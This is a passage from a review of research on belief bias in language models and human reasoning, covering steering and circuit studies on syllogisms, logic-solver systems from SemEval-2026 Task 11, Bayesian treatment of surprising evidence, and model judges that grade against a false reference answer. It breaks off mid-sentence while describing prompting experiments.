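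Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for such directions using two tasks. In one, the models judged whether syllogisms were valid. In the other, they judged whether single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", were true in the real world. For each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the last position before the answer, averaged them within each group, and subtracted:

validity direction = average over arguments the model called valid − average over arguments it called invalid

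plausibility direction = average over statements the model called true − average over statements it called false

The researchers grouped the items by the model's own answers, right or wrong, to find out what the model treats as valid or true.

To check that a direction affects behaviour, they used it as a steering vector. They added the validity direction to the model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". This had almost no effect in early layers, but in some late layers of Qwen2.5-32B it reversed nearly every verdict about validity. Steering with the plausibility direction did the same to verdicts about truth.

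They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 (angles of 58 to 50 degrees) across two models and two prompting styles, so the directions overlap a good deal but are not the same. One passage of the paper gives the lowest value as 0.48.

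Two tasks might produce similar directions just because they have similar prompts and a choice of two answers. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed directions for two control tasks. In one, the model judged whether a word such as "trees" names a broader or narrower class than another, using the same trios of terms as the syllogisms. In the other, it classified requests as harmful or harmless. The similarity of these directions to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

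There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. A biased model calls more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible, so grouping arguments by its answers puts some plausibility into the validity direction. This can't be the main source of the overlap, because chain of thought removed most of the bias from the models' answers without significantly lowering the similarity. The second concern, that part of the overlap might be a general direction for approval, is harder to dismiss. "Valid" and "true" are both ways of saying that something is correct, and neither control task has an answer with that meaning. A control task about correct and incorrect spelling, for example, would help to settle this.

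Steering also worked across the two tasks. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this cross-steering reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it reversed at most about half. Cross-steering worked in fewer layers in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen2.5-32B, which has a higher CE.

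If the overlap causes the bias, models with more overlap should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with 57 combinations of model and prompt. With prompting style held constant, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect (CE). The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.01 to 0.10, so the relationship is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Answering immediately instead of reasoning step by step was associated with a CE 0.19 higher, about three times the difference associated with a 0.1 increase in similarity.

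Chain of thought therefore seems to reduce the bias without separating the two directions. Perhaps working through the premises in writing makes a model rely less on plausibility when it answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only immediately before the answer, so their data can't show what happens during the written reasoning.

In their last experiment, they tried to remove the bias directly. They averaged the activations over all the validity problems and subtracted the average over all the plausibility problems. The resulting vector represents the difference between judging an argument and judging a statement. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer while the model judged syllogisms without writing out its reasoning.

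In Qwen2.5-32B, CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model still misjudged about 18 percent of the arguments, but its errors depended much less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent, but it lists the same 96.70 for this model with chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results at every layer, so these are best-case results.

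One interpretation is that the models had been partly judging whether the conclusion was true rather than whether it followed from the premises, and that the vector shifted them towards judging validity. This would fit the overlap between the directions, and it would be a less serious fault than an inability to reason.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Directions show that two concepts overlap, but not how a model gets from premises to a conclusion. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the components that do this in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 345 million parameters. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its score for the correct ending, C, with its score for B.

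Their main technique, activation patching, compares an intact argument with a spoiled one, in which, for example, another letter replaces the second B. The researchers copy activations from the intact run into the spoiled run, a piece at a time, to see which pieces bring back the right answer. The important components turned out to be a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. Kim and colleagues describe four steps:

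1. Early heads repeat the pattern of the first premise, "all A are B", which favours the wrong ending, B.
2. Other heads register that B has occurred twice.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the information about C to the end of the text, and C becomes the likelier ending.

So the model starts towards a wrong answer and then corrects it, which is unlike applying a rule of logic. But the procedure doesn't depend on what A, B and C stand for.

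Kim and colleagues tested whether they had found the whole mechanism by switching heads off, replacing their output with an average. On arguments written with letters, the model failed without the circuit's heads and performed as well as before with those heads alone. The same was true of arguments written in words with true premises. With false premises, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", the circuit was still necessary, but it no longer matched the full model's performance on its own.

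Kim and colleagues conclude that beliefs stored in other heads contaminate the reasoning. This test is weak evidence for that, because the full model did better than the circuit alone, so the other heads must have helped on balance. A second test supports their conclusion better, because it shows that particular words influence a step that should depend on form alone. That step is the choice between C and B, which the subject of the argument, A, should not affect. Changing A had no effect on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words it lowered the model's preference for the right ending, by amounts that varied widely between arguments.

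The circuit is also quite limited. Of the 15 syllogism forms that are valid without further assumptions, GPT-2 Medium completed only four correctly more than 60 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the other 11 ranged from 4 to 59 percent. The task included no invalid arguments, so it tests how the model draws conclusions rather than how it judges them, which is what belief bias concerns.

These findings are weak evidence about the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Patching and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies do not give to outsiders. Developers could run these experiments on their own models, but outsiders can only measure behaviour. Extrapolating from open models is risky because the mechanisms already vary among small ones. Kim and colleagues found similar steps in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, but Qwen models of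 similar size lowered the score of B at a different position in the text. In the larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed in more complicated ways. The largest model in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues has 32 billion parameters, and nobody has published a circuit for syllogisms in a model that writes thousands of words before it answers.

### Steering models towards logical form

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, computed a steering vector differently. They ran eight small open models on 2,400 syllogisms and subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Then, while the model judged 2,400 new syllogisms, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations about three quarters of the way through the layers, where information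 about validity and plausibility was easiest to extract.

They measure content effect in percentage points with the SemEval competition's metric, which also counts a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". In Llama 3.2 1B, steering lowered the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 points and raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 percent. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9 points, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0 to 83.3 percent. In two models with three billion parameters, steering did not improve on the original model at any strength.

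These failures occurred because steering changed the models' response criterion. Steering one way made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and steering the other way made them more accurate on invalid ones. The vector made the models more or less likely to answer "valid", but didn't help them tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Valentino and colleagues therefore made the direction of steering depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the activations for a new argument with stored activations for arguments whose validity is known. If most of the closest matches are valid, it steers towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had not responded, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 percent and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. In the other, Qwen2.5 3B, the content effect fell by about two points and accuracy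 stayed the same.

K-CAST in effect works out the answer first and then pushes the model towards it. Its success in Llama shows that the model's activations already contained much better information about validity than its answers did, not that the model had learned to reason better.

Steering also has drawbacks. It made ordinary English text slightly harder for the models to predict, by 2 percent in Llama 3.2 1B and almost 9 percent in Gemma 2 9B on the usual measure. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent in Gemma. Steering towards logical form can also do harm when a model should use factual knowledge. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model detects when a formally correct inference clashes with the facts, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 85.6 percent in Gemma, fell slightly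 in Llama, and stayed the same in Qwen.

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each syllogism with a version in letters, because nobody has beliefs about A, B and C. They recorded the model's activations for both versions, then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the activations for the letters from the activations for the words. The model reads each new syllogism twice. The Abstractors make their predictions from the first reading, and the method blends the predicted activations into several of the model's middle layers during the second.

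Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between congruent and incongruent problems, so a model needs both high accuracy and a small gap to score well. With the Abstractors, the average English score of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rose from 58.1 to 97.0, compared with 72.0 for chain of thought. Mistral-7B, which started lowest, rose from 30.2 to 96.1. The Abstractors were trained only on English and worked less well in other languages. The average rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

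Conventional fine-tuning, which changes some of the model's parameters, did about as well in English. In the other languages, the Abstractors scored slightly higher in the published averages, but those averages cover six models with Abstractors and only three with fine-tuning. On the three models tested with both, fine-tuning scored higher by about 2 points in the widely used languages and 3 in the others. The main advantage of the Abstractors is that a user can switch them off and get the original model back.

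### Extracting the form before judging

Other methods change the procedure rather than the activations, so that the verdict depends only on the form of the argument. *Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) presents Boethius, a method in which the language model performs every step. The model derives the logical form from the premises, then fits the concrete argument into that form and judges its validity. It writes out both stages in a partly formal notation, so a reader can check them. Ranaldi and colleagues report higher accuracy and a much smaller content effect than with earlier approaches. The method works with large models that follow examples in the prompt and with smaller ones trained on worked solutions.

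Translating arguments into logic goes further, because the language model no longer judges validity. The model turns each sentence into a formula, and a conventional program called a solver or theorem prover calculates whether the conclusion follows. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system of this kind built on Qwen3 4B, a small model prompted to write formulas in LaTeX, the notation common in mathematical papers. A short set of rules converts these formulas for the prover. On 500 English syllogisms from the competition's training set, the system was right 95.8 percent of the time, with a content effect of 2.3 points. When the same model judged the arguments directly, it was right 84.2 percent of the time, with a content effect of 14.7 points.

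The team also tested the system with parts removed. When the model wrote directly in the prover's own notation, 18 percent of its formulas had syntax errors and accuracy fell to 86.0 percent. When it wrote good formulas but judged them itself, without the prover, accuracy fell to 79.2 percent, below the result for plain English. The formulas still contained names such as "bird" and "animal", so translation alone had not removed the content. The prover, which ignores what the names mean, seems to have been responsible for most of the improvement.

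Checking whether a syllogism is valid doesn't require a prover. The lookup system described in the previous section, from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument as three plain sentences of the type "all A are B". A simple program then identified the argument's form and looked it up in a list of valid forms.

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument. A solver decided only the cases where the vote was three to two, which were 76 of 960. It overruled the majority in 30 of those cases and was right in 19. Overall accuracy rose from 93.4 to 94.3 percent.

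### A common test and its unstable score

SemEval-2026 Task 11 allows a rough comparison of these systems. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost equally among the four kinds. In subtask 1, systems judge whether English syllogisms are valid. Subtask 2 adds irrelevant sentences, and systems must identify the premises the conclusion depends on. Subtasks 3 and 4 repeat these tasks in twelve languages. The combined score, described earlier, is accuracy reduced by a penalty for content effect, measured here in percentage points. The table shows results for subtask 1.

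| System | What gives the verdict | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, rewriting and lookup | List of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Small trained model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash alone | Language model | 98.4 | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | Theorem prover | 95.3 | 3.2 | 39.1 |
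| Akinfaderin and Diallo, vote and tiebreak | Five classifiers, solver for ties | 94.3 | 2.9 | 41.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo, solver alone | Solver | 74.7 | 26.3 | 17.4 |

Akinfaderin and Diallo's results come from the 960 training items, and the others come from the 191 items of the official test. At least nine teams, including Fu and colleagues, scored 100. The trained model succeeded without a solver or a list.

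Gemini 3 Flash's combined score is less than half the lookup's, although the model misjudged only three or four arguments. The UFAL-CUNI team criticised the score for this reason. A single mistake among 191 arguments lowers accuracy in one of the four cells by about two points, which produces a content effect of about 1 and a combined score of about 58. The mistake may have nothing to do with belief, since some of Gemini's errors came from misreading the phrase "a number of".

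On the leaderboard, two entrants with 99.48 percent accuracy (one error) scored 57.7, while another with 97.91 percent (four errors) scored 95.8 and ranked above them. The higher-ranked entrant's content effect was almost zero, so its four errors must have fallen one in each cell.

Chance alone therefore produces a content effect. Suppose that a system has no bias and the same accuracy a in every cell, with N arguments per cell. The measured accuracies will still differ a little by luck. The competition's measure ignores the sign of each difference, so lucky differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The UFAL-CUNI team shows that the expected content effect is about

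200 × √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

With 98 percent accuracy and 48 arguments per cell, this comes to 2.3 points, which is enough to lower the combined score to about 45. Only four of the entries in subtask 1 had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would get by chance. A larger test would help only somewhat, since even with 1,000 arguments a single error would lower the score by more than 15 points. The CE score of Bertolazzi and colleagues keeps the sign of each difference, so it averages zero for an unbiased system.

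Some of the official labels were also wrong. The UFAL-CUNI team examined the 21 errors its system made on the 500 training items and found that the label was wrong in ten of them. Nine more depended on the reading of an ambiguous sentence, such as "it is not true that any flower is a plant", which could mean that no flowers are plants or that some are not. Only two were clear errors by the system. The test set seems to have had no wrong labels, but ambiguous sentences accounted for six of the system's ten errors there.

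Subtask 1 is therefore useful for identifying nearly perfect systems, but not for ranking those just below them. The harder subtasks separate the systems better. Shaikh and colleagues' system had perfect scores on the first three subtasks but only 89 percent accuracy on the fourth, which combines irrelevant sentences with twelve languages. Muhamad and colleagues' lookup system judged about 91 percent of the arguments in the fourth subtask correctly.

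### When there is no form to extract

A solver makes no logical mistakes, so the errors of these systems come from the translation into logic. The same basic design was right 100 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, about 95 percent with Qwen3 4B and 75 percent with the Llama 4 and Qwen3 models that Akinfaderin and Diallo used. On its own, their solver recognised 98 percent of the invalid arguments but only 52 percent of the valid ones, because almost any mistake in translation breaks the connection between premises and conclusion. One argument began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", meaning that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it as a statement beginning with "no", so the solver rejected a valid argument. Translation into French also damaged one of the syllogisms that Muhamad and colleagues tested, which lost a term because "chien" can translate both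 "dog" and "canine".

Translation can also reintroduce belief bias. Eight of the eleven cases where the solver wrongly overruled the vote involved implausible content. Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that absurd premises may be harder to translate, though eleven cases are too few to be sure.

These arguments were three short sentences long and written to have a definite form, which most scientific hypotheses lack. Take the hypothesis that a gut bacterium helps to cause Parkinson's disease by acting on a nerve. No set of accepted premises entails it, so an evaluator can't look it up in a list of valid forms or prove it with a solver. The steering methods have the same difficulty, because they learn from arguments labelled valid or invalid, and untested hypotheses have no such labels. Replacing the words with letters, as in "X helps to cause Y by acting on Z", leaves an evaluator with nothing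 to assess, because the case for or against the hypothesis depends partly on what biologists know about the bacterium, the disease and the nerve.

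## When is it a mistake to let prior belief count?

### Three questions about one claim

A reviewer who reads the case for the gut bacterium could be judging whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the hypothesis is probably true, or whether it is worth a laboratory's time and money. Prior belief is irrelevant to the first judgment, necessary for the second, and one consideration among several for the third. A single score for "quality" or "promise" doesn't show which judgment the reviewer made, so a low score for an unorthodox hypothesis may be a mistake or may be sensible.

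Prior belief can affect how carefully someone looks for an answer, even when it has no bearing on what the answer is. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly imagines two ways Cebes, a character in Plato, might reject Socrates' argument that people have immortal souls. In one, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely, and he finds that a word changes meaning halfway through. He would have accepted the argument in both cases without the disbelief, but only the second gives him a reason to reject it that should also convince someone who believes in immortal souls.

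Kelly allows some exceptions. Zeno's contemporaries were right to think that his proofs that nothing moves contained a mistake, although they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to find it. People can be more certain that things move than that they have checked a subtle argument properly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a three-line syllogism, because a competent reader can check it completely.

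Checking unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones also leaves flaws in the welcome ones undetected. Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, distinguishes this habit from "closing inquiry", which means discounting contrary evidence unless it is particularly strong. Kelly treats how much effort to spend on an argument as a practical matter that can depend on whether one has a flight to catch, but holds that how confident to be depends on the evidence. Uneven effort is harder to justify in a model judge than in a busy person, since the model can check agreeable arguments just as thoroughly with little extra effort.

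### Why a surprising result casts doubt on a study

If a friend in Berkeley says that a coyote walked past her house, most people will believe her. If she says it was a polar bear, they will assume that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Only the prior probability of her report differs between the two cases. The Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) uses this example to question whether confirmation bias can be separated from ordinary good reasoning.

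In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) report that the psychologist Jonathan Koehler put this defence into a Bayesian model in 1993. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior probability for a hypothesis and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Koehler's evaluator does this for both the hypothesis and the reliability of the source.

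A simple case shows how it works. Hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.1. A study of H has a 0.7 chance of being reliable, in which case it reports the truth 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it reports in favour of H half the time, whether H is true or not. In 1,000 such cases, the results would on average be:

| | Study supports H | Study opposes H |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable study, H true | 63 | 7 |
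| Reliable study, H false | 63 | 567 |
| Unreliable study, H true | 15 | 15 |
| Unreliable study, H false | 135 | 135 |
| Total | 276 | 724 |

Of the 276 studies that support H, 126 are reliable, so finding that a study supports H lowers the probability that it is reliable from 0.70 to 0.46. Of the 724 that oppose H, 574 are reliable, so finding that a study opposes H raises that probability to 0.79. If two studies used identical methods and an evaluator knows nothing else about them except their results, the evaluator should therefore trust the one with the expected result more.

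The favourable report still raises the probability of H from 0.10 to 0.28 (78 of the 276 cases), even as the study loses credibility. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives a more everyday example. When someone says that the Earth is flat, the claim becomes slightly more likely to be true, but the speaker also seems less reliable.

In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) derive the general rule that trust in a source falls when a trustworthy source would be less likely than the suspected alternative to give that report. In the table, reliable studies support H only 18 percent of the time and unreliable ones 50 percent, so a study that supports H loses some trust. By the same reasoning, a text message asking for money is worrying from a relative but suspicious from an acquaintance.

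This defence works only if the initial trust is about right. Suppose every study is reliable, but the evaluator still gives each one a 0.7 chance of being reliable. Then 18 percent of studies support H, 82 percent oppose it, and the evaluator's probability for H averages 0.076 after reading them. It should average 0.10, because a tenth of the hypotheses are true. Noor and Yang show that distrusting accurate evidence too much can strengthen whatever belief the evaluator already leans towards, even when the evaluator calculates correctly. An evaluator can therefore favour accepted ideas too much by being too suspicious of research in general.

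### Counting the prior twice

The study's reduced reliability of 0.46 and the hypothesis's new probability of 0.28 are both correct. But it is a mistake to use the reduced reliability to calculate the new probability, as if 0.46 were a fresh judgement of the study's methods.

Before the evaluator sees the result, the chance of a favourable report is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if H is true, and 0.22 if it is false. The report therefore favours H by about 3.5 to 1. An evaluator who first marks the study down to 0.46 gets chances of 0.68 and 0.32 instead, so the same report seems to favour H by only about 2.2 to 1. Applying the prior of 0.1 gives:

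correct: (0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.22) = 0.28

prior counted twice: (0.1 × 0.68) / (0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.32) = 0.19

The improbability of H has lowered the answer twice, once through the study's reliability and once directly. The correct way to use the revised reliability of 0.46 follows from Noor and Yang's formula. If the study is reliable, its report raises the probability of H to 0.5 (63 of 126 cases), and if it is unreliable, the probability stays at 0.1. Weighting these by the revised reliability gives the right answer, 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.28.

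The error grows with mixed evidence. Suppose two independent studies of this kind disagree, one supporting H and one opposing it. They should cancel out and leave H at its prior probability of 0.10. An evaluator who rates each study higher or lower depending on how well its result fits the prior, and then applies the prior, ends at 0.05. Another who starts at 0.90 and makes the same mistake ends at 0.95, so the two are further apart after reading the same balanced evidence.

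*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Ross in which 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it each read two invented studies of whether it deters crime, one with each result. Both groups favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views moved further apart. Lord and colleagues did not blame the students for interpreting the evidence in light of their beliefs, but for then using that evidence to strengthen the same beliefs, which they called a "sin". This double counting is clearly an error, but how often people make it is less certain. MacCoun finds strong support in later experiments for the uneven ratings but only weak support for the growing extremity, which several studies found only when people described their own change of view.

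Hahn and Harris (2014), in a review of research on bias, argue that balanced evidence need not leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, because people with opposing views may reasonably disagree about which source is reliable, and so about how much weight each report deserves. Noor and Yang's results narrow that argument. In their model, the same pair of conflicting studies can push Bayesians towards their own opposing views only if they also disagree about what unreliable studies tend to report, and not merely because they find a result surprising. For example, a sceptic might think that careless researchers usually find in favour of new treatments.

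Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that people make a related mistake because they can't remember how their beliefs are connected. In their example, Alice's neighbour Bob tells her every week that vaccines are dangerous. She comes to believe him a little, then trusts him more because he agrees with her, then believes him more. She forgets that her view of vaccines and her trust in Bob rest on the same conversations, and that if vaccines are safe, Bob is unreliable. The small errors from each step accumulate.

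Two evaluators can also count the same prior twice, even if each reasons well. Suppose a funding agency asks a model judge to rate the "evidence quality" of a study, and a panel then combines the rating with its own view of how plausible the hypothesis is. A rating of the methods alone would be 0.70, but the model gives 0.46 because the result was surprising. When the panel applies its prior of 0.1, the outcome is 0.19. The label "evidence quality" could mean either rating. The agency could ask for a rating of the methods alone and leave the prior to the panel, or it could ask for the final probability, 0.28, and tell the panel not to adjust it.

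### True enough to believe, or good enough to test

A probability doesn't settle what to do. MacCoun separates the prior and the strength of the evidence from the standard of proof, the probability at which an evaluator says yes. In a simple version, the standard depends on how bad the two possible errors are:

standard of proof = cost of a false yes / (cost of a false no + cost of a false yes)

If neglecting a true hypothesis is three times as bad as testing a false one, a hypothesis is worth testing when its probability is above 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The hypothesis at 0.28 passes, but it fails if double counting has lowered it to 0.19. For a medical guideline, wrongly recommending a treatment might be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it out, which raises the threshold to 0.9. An evaluator can therefore consistently recommend a trial of a treatment and advise doctors not to use it yet.

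Different standards of proof can justify different decisions about the same hypothesis but, as MacCoun points out, not different judgments of how strong the evidence is. A reviewer may demand more evidence before accepting a radical claim, but should not call a good experiment weak because the claim is radical.

Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing also depends on what the test would cost, what researchers would learn if it failed, and how many of them are already working on the question, none of which affects whether the hypothesis is true.

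### The case for and against conservatism in science

The main argument for conservatism is that most radical hypotheses are false. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 are true, and each gets one study of the kind described above. On average, about 8 true hypotheses and 218 false ones will receive support. An evaluator who accepted every supported hypothesis would be wrong more than 95 percent of the time. Hahn and Harris make the same point about screening for a rare cancer, where a test threshold set without accounting for the cancer's rarity produces many false alarms. The argument depends on an accurate estimate of how many radical hypotheses are true, and researchers seldom know this number.

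The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1963 essay on the function of dogma in research that commitment to a shared theory gives scientists precise expectations about which problems they can solve and what results they will get. Without those expectations, they would not recognise an anomaly. This is a reason for a community to hold on to its theories for a while, but it is not evidence that any particular theory is true.

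The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990, in work on the division of cognitive labour, that a scientific community can do better when some of its members pursue the less likely theory. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches to a problem is right, the standard one with probability 0.8 and its rival with probability 0.2, and that each team working on the right approach has a 50% chance of solving the problem. If all ten teams choose the standard approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 0.80. If six choose the standard approach and four the rival, it is 0.975. The four teams improve the community's chances even though each should think its own approach is probably wrong.

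Considering unlikely ideas also helps people judge the likely ones. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends partly on which alternative explanations people have thought of. He suggests that Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer simply by being another plausible explanation of why organisms suit their surroundings. People look for alternatives mainly when they dislike the existing explanation, so accepted theories tend to have fewer rivals than they should.

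It is also a mistake to favor an idea because it came first. Kelly describes a dogmatist with no initial opinion who consults two equally reliable authorities. He believes whichever he hears first and dismisses the other as misleading. The order of the evidence should make no difference, so a preference for an accepted theory is reasonable only as far as the total evidence supports that theory, however long people have accepted it.

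Most arguments for conservatism are about what to believe, and most arguments against it are about what to investigate, so they conflict less than they seem to. The community in the example can give the standard approach a probability of 0.8 and still assign four of its ten teams to the rival. But an evaluator that funds proposals in order of their probability of being true will send all ten teams to the standard approach.

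### When a preference becomes a bias

Hahn and Harris set three conditions for calling a tendency a bias in the sense that matters for rationality. The judgements must be wrong on average, not just sometimes. They must be wrong across a broad range of cases. They must also be less accurate than those of some other procedure that people could use.

A test that covers too narrow a range of cases can mislead. People seem optimistic when researchers ask about rare misfortunes, but the same measures make them look pessimistic about common ones. Similarly, a test made up only of accepted ideas that later proved wrong would make any sensible evaluator look too conservative.

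Applying these conditions, Hahn and Harris doubt that a century of research has established much systematic bias in people. They cite a simulation in which agents judged both a claim and one another's reliability. Some ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most reached the truth. MacCoun is more critical, because much of the research he reviews suggests that people misjudge the strength of the evidence itself, which a low prior does not justify.

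These conditions make the earlier definition of paradigm-conforming bias specific enough to test. An evaluator has the bias if, on average across a wide range of hypotheses, fit with accepted theory changes its ratings by more than the question allows, and a usable alternative would do better. How much the question allows depends on what the evaluator has to rate:

- **Strength of the argument or the methods.** Fit with accepted theory should make no difference. Researchers can test this by reversing a study's result while keeping its methods the same.
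- **Probability of being true.** The prior should count once. Of the hypotheses that an evaluator rates at 0.2, about one in five should turn out to be true, whether they are orthodox or not. If the unorthodox ones succeed more often than their ratings imply, and the orthodox ones less often, the evaluator is biased. This comparison can also expose a bad prior, which MacCoun calls "an open door to personal bias" and which no check of the evaluator's arithmetic would reveal.
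- **Worth of pursuit.** Fit may count through the probability of success, alongside the costs, the possible benefits and the work already under way. If two proposals are equal in all these respects and the evaluator still consistently prefers the orthodox one, the preference is a bias.

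## Do model judges grade by what they believe instead of what they are given?

Belief bias is easiest to detect in a task where the judge's beliefs should not matter. Many tests of AI systems give a model judge a question, a reference answer and the tested system's answer, called the candidate. The judge has to say whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. When the reference is right, a judge that follows it and a judge that relies on its own knowledge give the same grades, so a researcher has to use a false reference to tell them apart.

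### Marking with a false answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did this with thirteen judges and about 3,450 questions from four collections. One question asks how many UC schools (campuses of the University of California) there are in the United States. The original reference is 10. The researchers replaced it with 126 and had GPT-4o write a one-sentence candidate for each number. The correct verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference:

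| | Candidate: "There are 10" | Candidate: "There are 126" |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reference: 10** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Swapped reference: 126** | Incorrect | Correct |

Their measure compares a judge's accuracy in the two rows:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of 0 points. A judge that ignores the key and grades by the true answer gets everything right in the top row and everything wrong in the bottom row, so its gap is 100 points. A judge that marks every candidate wrong whenever the key looks false gets half of the bottom row right, so its gap is 50 points.

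The gaps were largest on science questions with random swaps, where the false reference is an answer of the same type from another question. The table shows how often seven of the judges accepted each kind of candidate when the reference was false.

| Judge | Accepted the true answer, against the key (%) | Accepted the answer in the key (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 0 | 100 | 0 |
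| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 98.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 25.4 | 94.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 76.0 | 92.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1 | 14.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9 | 47.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9 | 30.3 | 59.8 |

(GPT-4o's gap may be slightly smaller. The breakdown by candidate gives it an accuracy of 97.0 percent with the original references, not the 98.5 used for the gap.)

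Judges with similar gaps made different mistakes. GPT-4o rejected about 86 percent of the candidates whether they gave the true answer or the one in the key. It seems to have required an answer to be true and to match the key, and no candidate's answer could do both. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to marking by its own knowledge, since it accepted the true answer much more often than the one in the key. The small thinking version of Qwen-3 accepted most candidates of both kinds, as if either truth or a match with the key were enough.

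GPT-5, the newest judge Lee and colleagues tested, lost at most 2.8 points on any collection. That result doesn't support their claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of model judges.

### When judges ignore the key

To check that belief was the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap nearly vanished on general-knowledge questions. The judges could therefore grade against a replaced reference, and had trouble only when it contradicted what they believed.

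The same control suggests that only strong disagreement impairs a judge's marking. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. If any disagreement were enough to impair its marking, the judge should have marked worse with the original reference than with the new one, but it marked about equally well with both. The judge may have been unsure of its own answer, or both answers may have been acceptable. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" to a question about the separation of church and state where the original reference was "separationism".

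Other comparisons fit this explanation:

- **Plausibility of the swap.** GPT-4o's gap on science questions was 22.0 points when the false reference was a plausible one, such as "glaciers" for what Iceland is made of, less than half its gap with random swaps.
- **Fame.** Gaps were larger when the false reference was a famous person than an obscure one. A judge presumably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he did not play the Elephant Man.
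- **Stability of the fact.** Gaps were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

If strong beliefs cause the failure, larger models might be more prone to it because they store more knowledge. The results are mixed. On science questions with random swaps, the gap in the Qwen-2.5 family grew from 42.3 points with 7 billion parameters to 49.3 with 32 billion and 57.6 with 72 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, it shrank from 48.0 points with 8 billion parameters to 41.1 with 70 billion, which is still a large gap.

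Prompts helped only in part. Lee and colleagues tried several on GPT-4o:

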